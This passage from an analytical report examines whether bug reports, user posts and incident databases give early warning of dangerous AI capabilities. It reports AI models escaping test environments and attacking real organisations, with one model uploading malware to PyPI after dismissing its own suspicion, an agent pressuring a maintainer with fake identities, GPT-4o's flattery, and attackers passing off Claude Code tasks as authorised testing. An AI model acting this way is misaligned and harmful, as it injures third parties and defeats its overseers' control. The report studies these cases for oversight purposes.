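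Results from the following months show that one empty scan proves little. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find anything more in curl. The next day he counted 29 reports from Aisle. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, says that six of them became CVEs. Fort works for Aisle, which sells the system behind the reports, but the curl project published the CVEs itself. Three weeks later Anthropic's new scanner found the high-severity flaw. Anthropic hasn't said which model the scanner uses, so the difference might come from the model, the software around it or the amount of computing power used.

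Duplicates are a nuisance to maintainers but useful to anyone measuring capability. If one expert finds a flaw with an AI agent, the expert's skill may explain it. If five strangers report the same flaw in the same week, the tool becomes a much better explanation. Duplicates can also help estimate how many flaws are within reach. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both, and the same formula works for flaws:

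F ≈ n₁n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws that two searchers find and m is the number they share. If one finds 20, the other finds 15 and they share 10, about 30 flaws are within reach of searchers like them. When both use the same tool, m will be too large and the estimate too low.

Duplicate reports are good evidence of capability only if they are independent. Stenberg describes an "army of AI-using researchers" who take each newly published curl flaw and ask their models to find similar mistakes or gaps in the fix. Reports that follow a public fix may therefore show only that a model can extend a discovery, which is easier than making one. Since 26 October 2026, curl has also asked people to report minor flaws in public. This lets outsiders help check the reports, but reporters can now see one another's findings, so later duplicates will be weaker evidence.

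### Did the reports come before the developers' own warnings?

The answer depends on whether one counts the first real finding or the first visible change in the average.

| Date | Reports to maintainers | Developers' own findings |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | curl receives the invented HTTP/3 exploit; a researcher finds a real Linux flaw with OpenAI's o3 model | |
| August–September 2025 | Rogers and Aisle send curl real flaws found with AI | Google's Big Sleep finds a real flaw in curl |
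| February 2026 | Real AI reports replace invented ones at the kernel, by Kroah-Hartman's later account | OpenAI rates GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cyber capability |
| March 2026 | Kroah-Hartman and Tarreau describe the change publicly | |
| April 2026 | Stenberg publishes the 15–16% confirmation rate | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and restricts access to it |
| May 2026 | Torvalds complains of duplicates | Mythos finds one minor flaw in curl |
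| September 2026 | Aisle's reports fill much of curl's queue | Anthropic's scanner finds curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023 |

OpenAI's "High" rating covers models that could automate either attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of serious flaws. OpenAI applied it to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Individual reports of real flaws preceded the rating by five to nine months, but the average report began to shift only at about the same time as the rating. Maintainers described that shift publicly about a month later.

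The reports came several weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but they were not an early warning about that model, which few outsiders could use. In Stenberg's (2026) *[Daniel's week] April 24, 2026*, he wrote that, as far as he could tell, nobody had yet used the model on curl. The good reports of March and April must therefore have come mostly from other models. They were evidence that widely available AI could already find real flaws in well-tested code, which matters for judging how much a restricted model adds.

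Overall, the reports roughly matched the developers' warnings, but they were more useful as an independent check than as an early warning. Within two months of a test result that OpenAI considered inconclusive, maintainers of some of the world's most widely used software had confirmed that AI was finding real flaws in it. A developer that had closely read the detailed reports from autumn 2025 might have reached the same conclusion sooner, but only if it had disregarded the quality of the average report.

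Outsiders also learn of serious findings late, because maintainers keep them secret until a fix is ready. The curl project received the report of the September flaw on the 15th. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced on 7 October that a serious flaw existed, and the project released the details on the 14th, 29 days after the report. The maintainers knew of the flaw within hours, so a regulator that wanted the earliest signal would have to ask them instead of waiting for the CVE.

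### Better tools or more people looking

Kroah-Hartman's two guesses are hard to separate by counting flaws. Suppose a program contains F flaws that AI could find, each search has a chance p of finding any one of them, and people run E independent searches. The expected number of flaws found is

F × [1 − (1 − p)ᴱ]

Suppose there are 100 flaws, and each search has a 1% chance of finding any given flaw. In 50 searches, people find about 40 of them. If the number of searches doubles, they find about 63. If better tools double the chance to 2% instead, they find about 64.

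The number of searches has grown. AISLE (2026) says that Stenberg's post about the Mythos scan led to much more research and then many more reports, ending in a release with 18 CVEs, a record for curl at the time. In this case, publicity increased searching as well as reporting. But the surge had started before that post, since Stenberg had already described the doubled volume in April. Searching is also cheap. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes a calculation by Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them would have cost $128,000 in engineers' time.

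However, more searchers with the same tools would not explain why the share of correct reports tripled. New searchers would probably be less skilled, and the easiest flaws would run out, so the share would, if anything, fall. Better tools are a more natural explanation. Part of the improvement may be in checking suspected flaws rather than finding them. Stenberg notes that reports now often include a working reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw, which used to be difficult to write and now takes a prompt or two. An agent that runs its own reproducer can discard its mistakes before a human sees them. The confirmation rate could then rise a great deal even if the model noticed no more flaws than before. This would still make an attacker more capable, because it removes most of the work of sorting good leads from bad.

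The end of the bounty is another possible cause, since it removed a reason to submit doubtful claims. It could explain a higher confirmation rate, but not a higher number of confirmed flaws or why the kernel and other projects changed at about the same time. Stenberg named more than 25 projects whose developers said they saw the same trend, including Firefox, Python and Wireshark. Bounties don't fully explain the bad reports of 2025 either. According to HackerOne's data, comparable projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, received about as many reports as before or slightly fewer. An audience member at Stenberg's talk in February said that a project with no bounty had seen a 600% increase.

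Changes in what counts as a vulnerability make the latest figures harder to compare with earlier ones. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that curl has gradually raised its requirements for a low-severity flaw, and that the team now classes far-fetched cases as ordinary bugs. Anthropic's scanner reported 45 suspected vulnerabilities in November, of which the team accepted 5, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected 4. The 11% confirmation rate is lower than the spring's 15–16%, but some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities in April.

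The share of reports that identify any real problem depends less on how the project defines a vulnerability. It was 91% for the scanner's batch and nearly 60% for ordinary reports earlier in 2026, of which about 43% described ordinary bugs and 15–16% described vulnerabilities. By this measure, the scanner was much more accurate than the average reporter, although it was poor at judging which problems mattered for security. Linux has also tightened its definitions. According to *Linus Does Not Want Your AI Vibes in security@kernel.org* (2026), its documentation now excludes bugs that only an administrator could trigger and attacks that need billions of attempts under laboratory conditions.

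A backlog of old bugs could also explain part of the rise in reports. Tarreau, whom rgmoore (2026) quotes in *Significant raise of reports*, suspects that people are reporting bugs faster than programmers write them and may be clearing that backlog. If so, reports will eventually fall even as AI improves, and a developer would be wrong to interpret the fall as a loss of capability or a sign that its safeguards were working.

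A controlled test could do much to separate the effect of better models from the effect of more searching. A developer could give models from 2025 and 2026 the January 2025 version of curl, with the same agent software and computing budget, and count how many of the 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026 each model finds. Many of those flaws had been in the code for years, so the older version should contain them. Since the number of searches would be fixed, any difference would come from the models. The main difficulty is that newer models may have seen the published fixes in training, so the test should use flaws that became public after training ended.

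### The reports seldom name a model

Even if the number of correct reports clearly rose, a developer could not tell from that whether its own model was responsible. Stenberg says that reporters rarely mention which AI they used and that the curl team doesn't care, because a flaw needs fixing however it was found. By October 2026 he believed that all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI to some extent. Comparing AI-assisted reports with others from the same period is therefore no longer possible.

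Bug reports that name a tool often don't say which model it used or how much the tool's other software helped. Aisle's system can use different models, so a reader who knows only that Aisle found six flaws can't attribute them to a particular model. A model developer could search its logs for sessions that examined the faulty function before the report arrived, but it would have no logs from open-weight models run on private hardware.

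Maintainers could ask reporters how they used AI, but curl's form failed because reporters expected that admitting AI use would count against them. They would have less reason to lie if maintainers asked after confirming the flaw. The useful details would be the model and version, the agent software, the number of failed runs and the hours a human spent. Without these details, bug reports are evidence about publicly available AI as a whole. That evidence is more useful to a regulator who wants to know whether society's software is at risk than to a developer deciding how to restrict one model.

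### Finding a flaw and using it

A confirmed vulnerability can still be hard to exploit in a real attack. The serious curl flaw is a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after freeing it. A post on daniel.haxx.se describes how a malicious server could place its own data in that memory and make curl execute it. The report proved that this was possible and included a complete environment for reproducing it. Outside that environment, the attacker would need to know the victim's type of processor, get the victim to upload about 135 kilobytes to the attacker's server, and fit the code into about 23 bytes. The program would also have to reserve memory in the right order, which varies between Linux distributions. Most attempts would probably just crash the program.

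Few other reports go that far. A reproducer usually shows only that a flaw exists, for instance by causing a crash, and that is all the maintainers need to fix it. Reporters have little reason to spend days on a reliable exploit that no one will pay for. The reports could therefore understate how well AI writes exploits, and a low average severity is poor evidence that it writes them badly. They also cover only flaws in source code. Breaking into a company usually takes other skills that maintainers never see, such as stealing passwords and moving between machines without being noticed.

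Attackers don't report the flaws they find, and Stenberg warns that criminals can run the same tools as everyone else while projects struggle to keep up with fixes. The number of reports also depends on whether projects accept them. The exhausted curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July 2026 (daniel.haxx.se, *What the bliss taught us*, 2026). The official count fell to zero, although AI could still find flaws in curl as well as it had in June.

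## Single cases and who noticed first

Security bug reports seldom name the model that found a flaw. Some individual cases do, and they are dated, so we can work out who noticed something first and what earlier tests had found. The first to notice were sometimes users and sometimes the developer or the organisation under attack.

### Photo locations and o3

OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models on 16 April 2025. Within two days, users on X were posting examples of ChatGPT working out where a photograph was taken. PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) reports a test on eight of its staff's own photos and counts five correct answers. The scoring was inconsistent. PetaPixel accepted an answer that was about a mile off for a spot in Athens and one that named the wrong district for a street in Istanbul, but rejected an answer for a sculpture in Prague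 that was only a 12-minute walk from the right place. If naming the right town is enough, the model succeeded six times out of eight.

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which describes that model's safety tests, reports that GPT-4V generally could not locate a photo more precisely than the city. OpenAI concluded that people were less likely to find someone's exact location with the model alone. The system card for the later model o3 (OpenAI, 2025) reports that o3 nearly always refused to identify people in photos in tests, but it reports no test of whether o3 could identify places. A stalker who has a picture taken from somebody's balcony already knows the person's name and needs only the place.

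But users may not have been the first to know about the ability. According to Manual do Usuário's *ChatGPT can guess the location of photos*, an example in OpenAI's launch announcement seems to have started the craze. Users then showed how well the model did on ordinary photos without famous landmarks.

Willison (2025), in *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, gave o3 a picture to locate, taken at a bar in El Granada, a small town in California. After almost seven minutes of zooming in on number plates and plants, the model guessed Cambria, about 200 miles away, with the El Granada area as its second choice. Willison had switched off ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats, but later learned that the model also had access to the user's rough location, which made the result weak evidence. Photos from rural Madagascar and Buenos Aires were a better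 test, because knowing that Willison was in California could not have helped. The model gave convincing answers for both, even without the location data that cameras store in image files.

Other people soon ran their own tests. *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (Willison, 2025) describes a contest in GeoGuessr, a game in which players locate street photographs. Sam Patterson, a highly ranked player, guessed closer than o3 in three of five rounds but narrowly lost on points, because o3 was especially close in the two rounds it won. After the journalist Kelsey Piper claimed that o3 had identified the exact beach in one of her photos, the blog Astral Codex Ten tested the claim in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*. Anyone with a subscription and a photo could run such a test, and the results were fun to share, a combination that few dangerous capabilities offer.

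OpenAI responded in a statement to the news site TechCrunch, and PetaPixel reprinted the statement. OpenAI said that identifying locations was useful in emergencies, that it trained its models to refuse requests for private information, and that it monitored for abuse. It announced no new restriction in the statement.

### A Linux flaw that o3 found

On 22 May 2025, 36 days after o3's release, the security researcher Sean Heelan reported a more dangerous ability in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*. Heelan used o3 to find a previously unknown flaw in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The case closely resembles the invented file server post, except that Heelan did not write an exploit.

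Heelan had already found a flaw in how ksmbd checks logins by examining the code by hand. To see whether o3 could find the same flaw, Heelan gave it about 3,300 lines of relevant code, a short description of ksmbd and an instruction to look for use-after-free flaws, the same type as the serious one in curl. Heelan ran this request 100 times with o3 and 100 times with each of two Anthropic models.

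| Model | Code supplied | Runs that found the known flaw |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3,300 lines | 8 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3,300 lines | 3 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3,300 lines | 0 of 100 |
| o3 | 12,000 lines | 1 of 100 |

In the first 100 runs, o3 also concluded 66 times that the code had no flaw and produced 28 false reports. With the 8 correct reports, these figures add up to 102, perhaps because a few runs contained more than one report. Heelan considers o3 two to three times as good as Sonnet 3.7 on this task, but if the models were equally good, a gap as wide as 8 to 3 would still arise by chance about one time in five.

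The new flaw turned up when Heelan gave o3 the larger set of code. The output of one run that had missed the known flaw described a similar mistake in the code that logs a user off. One connection could free a piece of memory while another connection to the same session was still using it. Heelan put the ratio of useful to useless reports at about 1 to 50.

Unlike most user reports, this one gives the number of attempts as well as the number of successes. Heelan also published the prompts, so readers can see how much a human contributed. Heelan, an expert, chose the code, named the type of flaw and recognised one real discovery among dozens of false ones, which a novice probably could not have done. But o3 had no agent software or tools, so it could not test whether the flaws it reported were real. Heelan also learned from the model's report that the fix he had proposed for the earlier flaw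 was inadequate.

OpenAI's tests had placed o3 below the company's "High" threshold for cyber capability. Pattern Labs, an outside firm, also tested o3, which solved none of its four hard challenges. The firm concluded that the model would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited assistance. Heelan's result is consistent with this, since finding a flaw with an expert's help is much easier than carrying out an attack. But the published tests relied mainly on prepared challenges and simulated networks, so they gave little evidence of how o3 would do on real code that many experts had already examined.

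OpenAI's tests also allowed fewer attempts, counting a capture-the-flag challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 tries. If a model finds a flaw in one run out of 100, 12 tries have only an 11% chance of revealing it. OpenAI did warn that its results were lower bounds, and that longer runs or different software might reveal more capability. Heelan's post was an early and unusually precise example of this, though a developer could easily have dismissed it because 99 runs in 100 had failed.

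### Complaints about flattery and quality

Users were also the first to complain about two changes in how models behaved or performed. Neither was a dangerous capability, but both show how developers respond when complaints conflict with test results.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users found the new version obsequious. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday was sure something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, four days after the release began.

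Before release, the update did well on most of OpenAI's behaviour tests, and the small group of trial users seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. Some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company trusted the favourable results and released it anyway. Employees had noticed a problem before the public did, but OpenAI acted only after the public had used the model.

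OpenAI had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers and may have contributed to the problem. A user may enjoy each compliment and still complain after a day of them, so ratings of individual answers are a poor substitute for reports of what people have noticed over time.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let behaviour problems block a release, even if testers' judgement was the only evidence.

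Anthropic took longer to explain complaints about its Claude models in August and September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) says the problem initially looked like normal variation. Anthropic eventually traced it to three separate faults in the systems that run its models, and closed the incident on 17 September, according to its *Model output quality* (2025). Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) quotes the company's dates for two of the faults. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and grew worse in the final week. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and a smaller model from 26 August to 5 September.

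The company's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Willison's *Anthropic*, a blog post about the company's own analysis, quotes another reason, which is that privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. A complaint on X gave the engineers a reason to investigate, but they still lacked the conversation they needed to examine.

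Much the same thing happened again in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes about a month of complaints to three changes in the software around its models:

- On 4 March Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning, and reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that repeatedly erased the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and fixed it on 10 April.
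- On 16 April it told the model to write shorter answers, and withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Engineers began investigating in early March, but at first neither their tests nor their own use of the product reproduced the problems. Two unrelated changes, one an internal experiment, had hidden the bug from them. A broader set of tests later showed that the instruction to be brief had lowered scores by 3% on one evaluation. Anthropic credited users who had sent feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples. A developer that can't reproduce a report should check whether its staff are using the same version as the public before deciding the report is wrong.

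The date of publicity was a poor guide to when the faults occurred. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described the complaints in *Fortune* on 14 April, after Anthropic had fixed two of the problems and before it introduced the third.

OpenAI probably reacted faster because the flattery affected most conversations at once. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a low reporting rate would produce many similar complaints within hours. The faults in Claude were intermittent and affected fewer requests. A dangerous ability that appears in one run out of 100 would look more like the faults in Claude, and a developer might take just as long to recognise it.

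Developers can also look for problems that users never report. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used its own models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user was becoming upset. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. In one, a user lost data after running a macro that deleted whole spreadsheet rows, and the fault became apparent only from the user's reaction. The search also found mistakes that users did not seem to have noticed. This method would be less useful for finding dangerous capabilities, because a user who has just obtained a working exploit is more likely to be pleased than upset.

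### Attacks found in Anthropic's records

Anthropic itself detected the espionage campaign that it disclosed in November 2025. No user report could have been expected, because the users were the attackers. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, about four months after the general release of its coding agent, Claude Code. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the agent against roughly 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers had split the work into harmless-looking tasks and claimed to be security staff running authorised tests. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80–90% of the campaign. The company banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and informed the authorities.

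Anthropic's earlier tests had shown its models' cyber skills doubling in six months, so the ability was no surprise, but the company said it had not expected attackers to use it on such a scale so soon. The disclosure also said that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, a weakness that a boastful forum post would probably leave out. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces of the attack, so outsiders had to take its account largely on trust.

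Anthropic also had records of its models breaking into real organisations during cyber tests, but it missed the break-ins for about three months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs. Staff began searching on 23 July 2026 and had identified all three by the next day, so the delay came from not looking sooner.

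Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had read 10,000 of the transcripts at random, it would have had a 36% chance of seeing at least one of the six. It found them because it knew to look for signs that a model had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed.

The models used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, so the incidents revealed more about propensity than about capability. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it was on the real internet but persuaded itself otherwise, and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into the differences among three uncontrolled incidents. All three models were running without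 the filters used on public versions, so ordinary users could hardly have discovered the same behaviour.

Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had detected the break-in. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Detecting the malware did not reveal that an AI model had written it during a test.

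### Break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, detected an attack through its own monitoring, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026). The monitoring used a language model to sort security alerts and link related ones. The attacker, an autonomous agent system, had uploaded a malicious dataset, stolen credentials and moved between several internal systems over a weekend.

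At that point Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible. According to IST, a joint disclosure with OpenAI on 21 July attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, which had escaped from a test environment. Hugging Face was therefore the first to report the break-in publicly, and OpenAI supplied the explanation five days later. OpenAI might have noticed something privately before then, but Hugging Face had already contained the attack without knowing its source.

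Hugging Face first tried to use commercial models to analyse the attacker's commands, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran an open-weight model on its own hardware to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. A developer that wants detailed reports from victims may need to give them access to models without these filters.

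Hugging Face's alarm also helped to reveal three attacks on other organisations that had nothing to do with OpenAI. It preceded OpenAI's disclosure, which prompted Anthropic to search its own transcripts and find the incidents from April. But few organisations are as well equipped as Hugging Face. IST suggests that Hugging Face may have detected the attack more easily because it is an AI company that uses AI for defence.

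The person an AI agent targets can sometimes notice what it is doing. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. IST reports that the maintainer recognised the attempt and refused. The maintainer was well placed to notice because the agent had to persuade a human. The same was true when an agent attacked a matplotlib maintainer in a blog post.

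Information Age reported in November 2026, in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, that an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June and that the government learned of the breach only in September. This suggests that the government did not discover the breach itself, though the date it was notified does not establish when OpenAI first noticed.

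The agents in both the Hugging Face and Medicare cases were working for OpenAI. No customer was using a released product, so these cases are evidence about what affected organisations can detect, not about how well user reports work.

### PromptLock, a false alarm

On 26 August 2025 the security firm ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. The program, which ESET named PromptLock, used an open-weight OpenAI model to write its attack scripts as it ran. ESET found it on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. The firm said that PromptLock looked like an unfinished project or a demonstration and that there was no sign it had been used in real attacks.

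Within about a week, researchers at New York University identified the program as their own prototype, which they had uploaded during testing, and ESET corrected its account. Many headlines had left out ESET's original caution, so readers could easily have concluded that criminals were already using such software.

The alarm about criminal use of PromptLock was false, but the program and the ability it demonstrated were real. An incident database would be right to remove it from a list of attacks. An assessment of what open-weight models can do should keep it, with a note that university researchers built it and that it doesn't show how many criminals could do the same.

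### How far the cases generalise

A well-documented case can show that a model has an ability. Heelan's post is good evidence that o3 could find an unknown flaw in Linux under the conditions he described, even if many other people tried and failed. A case can also show how often a model succeeds if the reporter counts the failures, as Heelan did. But a collection of cases cannot show how often users notice dangerous capabilities first, because people remember and write about some kinds of discovery far more than others.

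Suppose users are first to notice a fraction u of all new capabilities. If the public hears about a fraction a of users' discoveries and a fraction b of everyone else's, users will account for this share of the known cases:

ua / (ua + (1 − u)b)

If users are the first to notice a capability 20% of the time, and the public hears about 90% of those cases but only 10% of the rest, users will appear to have been first in 69% of publicly known cases. This bias is plausible because a developer that finds a capability in testing may mention it in one line of a long document or not at all. The opposite bias is also possible for cyber capabilities, since criminals and bug hunters keep their discoveries to themselves.

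None of these cases clearly shows a user discovering a severe capability that the developer knew nothing about. OpenAI had advertised o3's ability to reason about images and had measured its improving cyber skills. Users mainly showed that the abilities went further in practice than the published tests suggested.

| Case | First to notice | Timing | Earlier tests | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
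| o3 locates photos | Users, perhaps prompted by OpenAI's example | Within 2 days of release | Older model rarely more precise than the city; none reported for o3 | OpenAI pointed to existing safeguards |
| o3 finds a Linux flaw | An expert user | Within 36 days of release | Below OpenAI's "High" threshold | Linux developers fixed the flaw |
| GPT-4o's flattery (behaviour) | Some OpenAI testers, then users | Before release; within days of it | Mostly favourable | OpenAI withdrew the update |
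| Claude's faults, 2025 (quality) | Users | Up to a month before the fixes | Missed the decline | Anthropic fixed three faults |
| Espionage with Claude Code | Anthropic | About 4 months after general release | Rapidly rising cyber skills | Anthropic banned accounts and warned victims |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests | Anthropic | About 3 months after the earliest | Happened during testing | Anthropic paused its cyber tests |
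| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face | Within days of the attack | Happened during testing | OpenAI identified its models |
| Medicare portal breach | Apparently not the government | Government learned about 3 months later | Not a released product | Australia began planning tighter rules |
| PromptLock | ESET, which mistook its origin | Corrected in about a week | University prototype | ESET revised its account |

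## What AI incident databases capture

Several organisations collect cases like these in public databases of AI incidents. Most entries describe harm that a journalist or institution has already made public, so a developer or regulator is less likely to find early accounts of dangerous capabilities there.

### How an entry gets in

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018. He modeled it on aviation, where investigators archive accidents so that the industry can learn from them. Anyone can submit a source, such as a news article, a court filing or a company notice. Human editors decide whether it describes a new incident, adds to an old one or falls outside the database's scope. Atherton's round-ups list 101 new entries for August to October 2025 and 148 for May to July 2026. By mid-November 2026 the newest entry was number 1828.

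*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a source to give adequate evidence of a specific event in which an identifiable AI system helped cause harm or near harm. To judge cause, editors ask whether much the same harm would probably have happened without the AI.

Under these rules, the programmer's post about the file server would be an "issue", the editors' category for flaws and demonstrations that have not harmed or nearly harmed anyone. An attack on a live server could count as near harm if the owner's firewall stopped it, but usually not if the model's own safeguards did.

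The guide also ranks the sources that can establish an incident. Official documents come first, followed by independent reporting and then specialised or local sources. First-hand social media posts come fourth, for cases where they are the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate them. The guide advises against screenshots of unknown origin.

The OECD's monitor relies entirely on news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day supplies clusters of articles about AI. A small language model removes irrelevant clusters, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible future harm) or unrelated. The models then check the individual articles in each cluster and change its label if most of them support a different one. To avoid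 counting an event twice, the software compares each new entry with the ten most similar existing ones, but it still tends to treat articles that appear more than four days after the first coverage as a separate event. The OECD is developing a way for the public to submit incidents.

AIAAIC, another public collection, covers controversies about AI and automation as well as incidents, so it isn't limited to harmful events. Other projects reuse its entries. For example, Globaia's *The Risks* drew on AIAAIC and other databases for a sample of 148 incidents.

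MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify entries in the AI Incident Database by type of risk, cause and severity, and doesn't collect incidents of its own.

| Collection | Source of entries | Who classifies them | Size | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submissions and editors' own research | Human editors | 1828 was the newest entry number in mid-November 2026 | Days to years after the event |
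| OECD monitor | News articles | Language models | About 19,565 in early December 2026, including hazards | One to four days after the news |
| MIT tracker | AI Incident Database | Language models | Same incidents as its source | Follows its source |

Some published figures for a database's size count reports instead of incidents. Globaia, for instance, says the AI Incident Database has over 5,000 entries. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of the whole database, counted 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them, so Globaia's figure almost certainly refers to reports.

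### Cyber capabilities and user reports

Only 11 of the 148 entries from May to July 2026 (7%) fall into Atherton's group for AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, while 52 (35%) involve scams and political influence campaigns. Few of those 11 entries concern dangerous capabilities. They include ransomware run by a language model and an extortionist who used AI to break into a cloud computing account, but also a support bot that helped people take over Instagram accounts and a trading bot that somebody tricked with a message in Morse code.

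Cyber news is more common in the OECD's collection. Of the 18 newest entries on the public list of its monitor, *AIM*, in early December 2026, seven were mainly about cyberattacks or encryption. Three described specific attacks, on an internet provider, Greek ministries and Canadian government networks. The other four were warnings or advice from officials. One of these was the US National Security Agency's warning that AI had revealed weaknesses in current encryption, so a hazard entry can record a real new capability, but that information came from AI companies, not users. The same list includes Elon Musk's warning that AI might cause human extinction, which gives developers no information about what any current model can do.

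The share of entries that began with a user's report is unknown. The AI Incident Database has no field for who first noticed an event, and the OECD's monitor starts from news articles, even when a user's post prompted those articles.

Entries do not always depend on journalists, though. Of the five newest reports on the AI Incident Database home page in mid-November 2026, four came directly from organisations involved: a research group, a medical chamber, a city government and a medical school. The fifth came from a news agency, and none came from an individual user. The research group, Epoch AI, reported that agents run by a safety-testing firm had tried to exploit its website. Epoch AI did not name the models because it had not verified which ones they were.

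### Delay and news bias

Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X directly partly because they thought existing databases were unsuitable for detecting scheming. They argue that journalists prefer novel or emotive stories, especially those with a human victim or measurable harm such as a death, so databases that rely on news will tend to omit technical incidents. They add that an entry can take days, weeks or months to appear, while an emergency response may need information within hours.

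The AI Incident Database's records support the complaint about delay. Of the first 50 entries in the batch from May to July 2026, 20 concern events from before 2026. Some of these were added late because Atherton had deliberately gone back through old local coverage to fill gaps. But editors can also be slow to add recent events. The database dates the OpenClaw agent's attempt to delete its user's emails to 23 February 2026. That entry has a higher number than one for an event on 4 June, so editors probably added it more than three months after the attempt.

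The OECD's monitor is much faster, but it records an event only after news articles about it appear. If a bug hunter describes a model's new ability on a blog in March and a newspaper picks up the story in June, the monitor will record it in June. It will never record an ability that gets no news coverage.

The bias against technical incidents is harder to measure. The Loss of Control Observatory records far more incidents than the AI Incident Database, but most caused no significant harm, so the database's editors would have rejected many of them even if they had seen them all.

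Atherton accepts much of this criticism. Interviewed in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Atherton said that journalists cover only some incidents and that people submit only some of that coverage, but still considered news one of the best public sources. The database's stated purpose is to help people learn from past failures, and a three-month delay matters far less for that than for early warning.

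Companies could supply better information than journalists, but they have reasons not to. McGregor (2026) points out in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that people who sue a company may be able to obtain its written records of harm. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Many companies instead collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, and keep them private. Some of the most useful user reports about capabilities may therefore be in company files that database editors cannot see.

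Editors have also tried to record developers' official responses to incidents, a practice borrowed from cybersecurity, but *From Incidents to Insights* found very few such responses.

### How consistently people classify incidents

Careful readers of the same entry may disagree about what happened. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and two systems for classifying them. It concludes that some kinds of incident are inherently ambiguous and that editors cannot avoid uncertainty about the facts.

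For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated 10 incidents. Their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act but only 0.31 for the severity of harm.

The researchers then compared eight language models with the ratings the experts agreed on after discussion. Four models did worse than chance on the AI Act's risk levels. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts' final ratings at least as well as the two experts had agreed with each other on all five classifications. That is a low standard for severity. The researchers also revised the instructions using the same 10 incidents they tested the models on, so they plan a larger test.

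An analyst looking for the most dangerous capabilities should read the sources rather than rely on the severity score, which measures harm rather than capability.

### Openness can make a developer look worse

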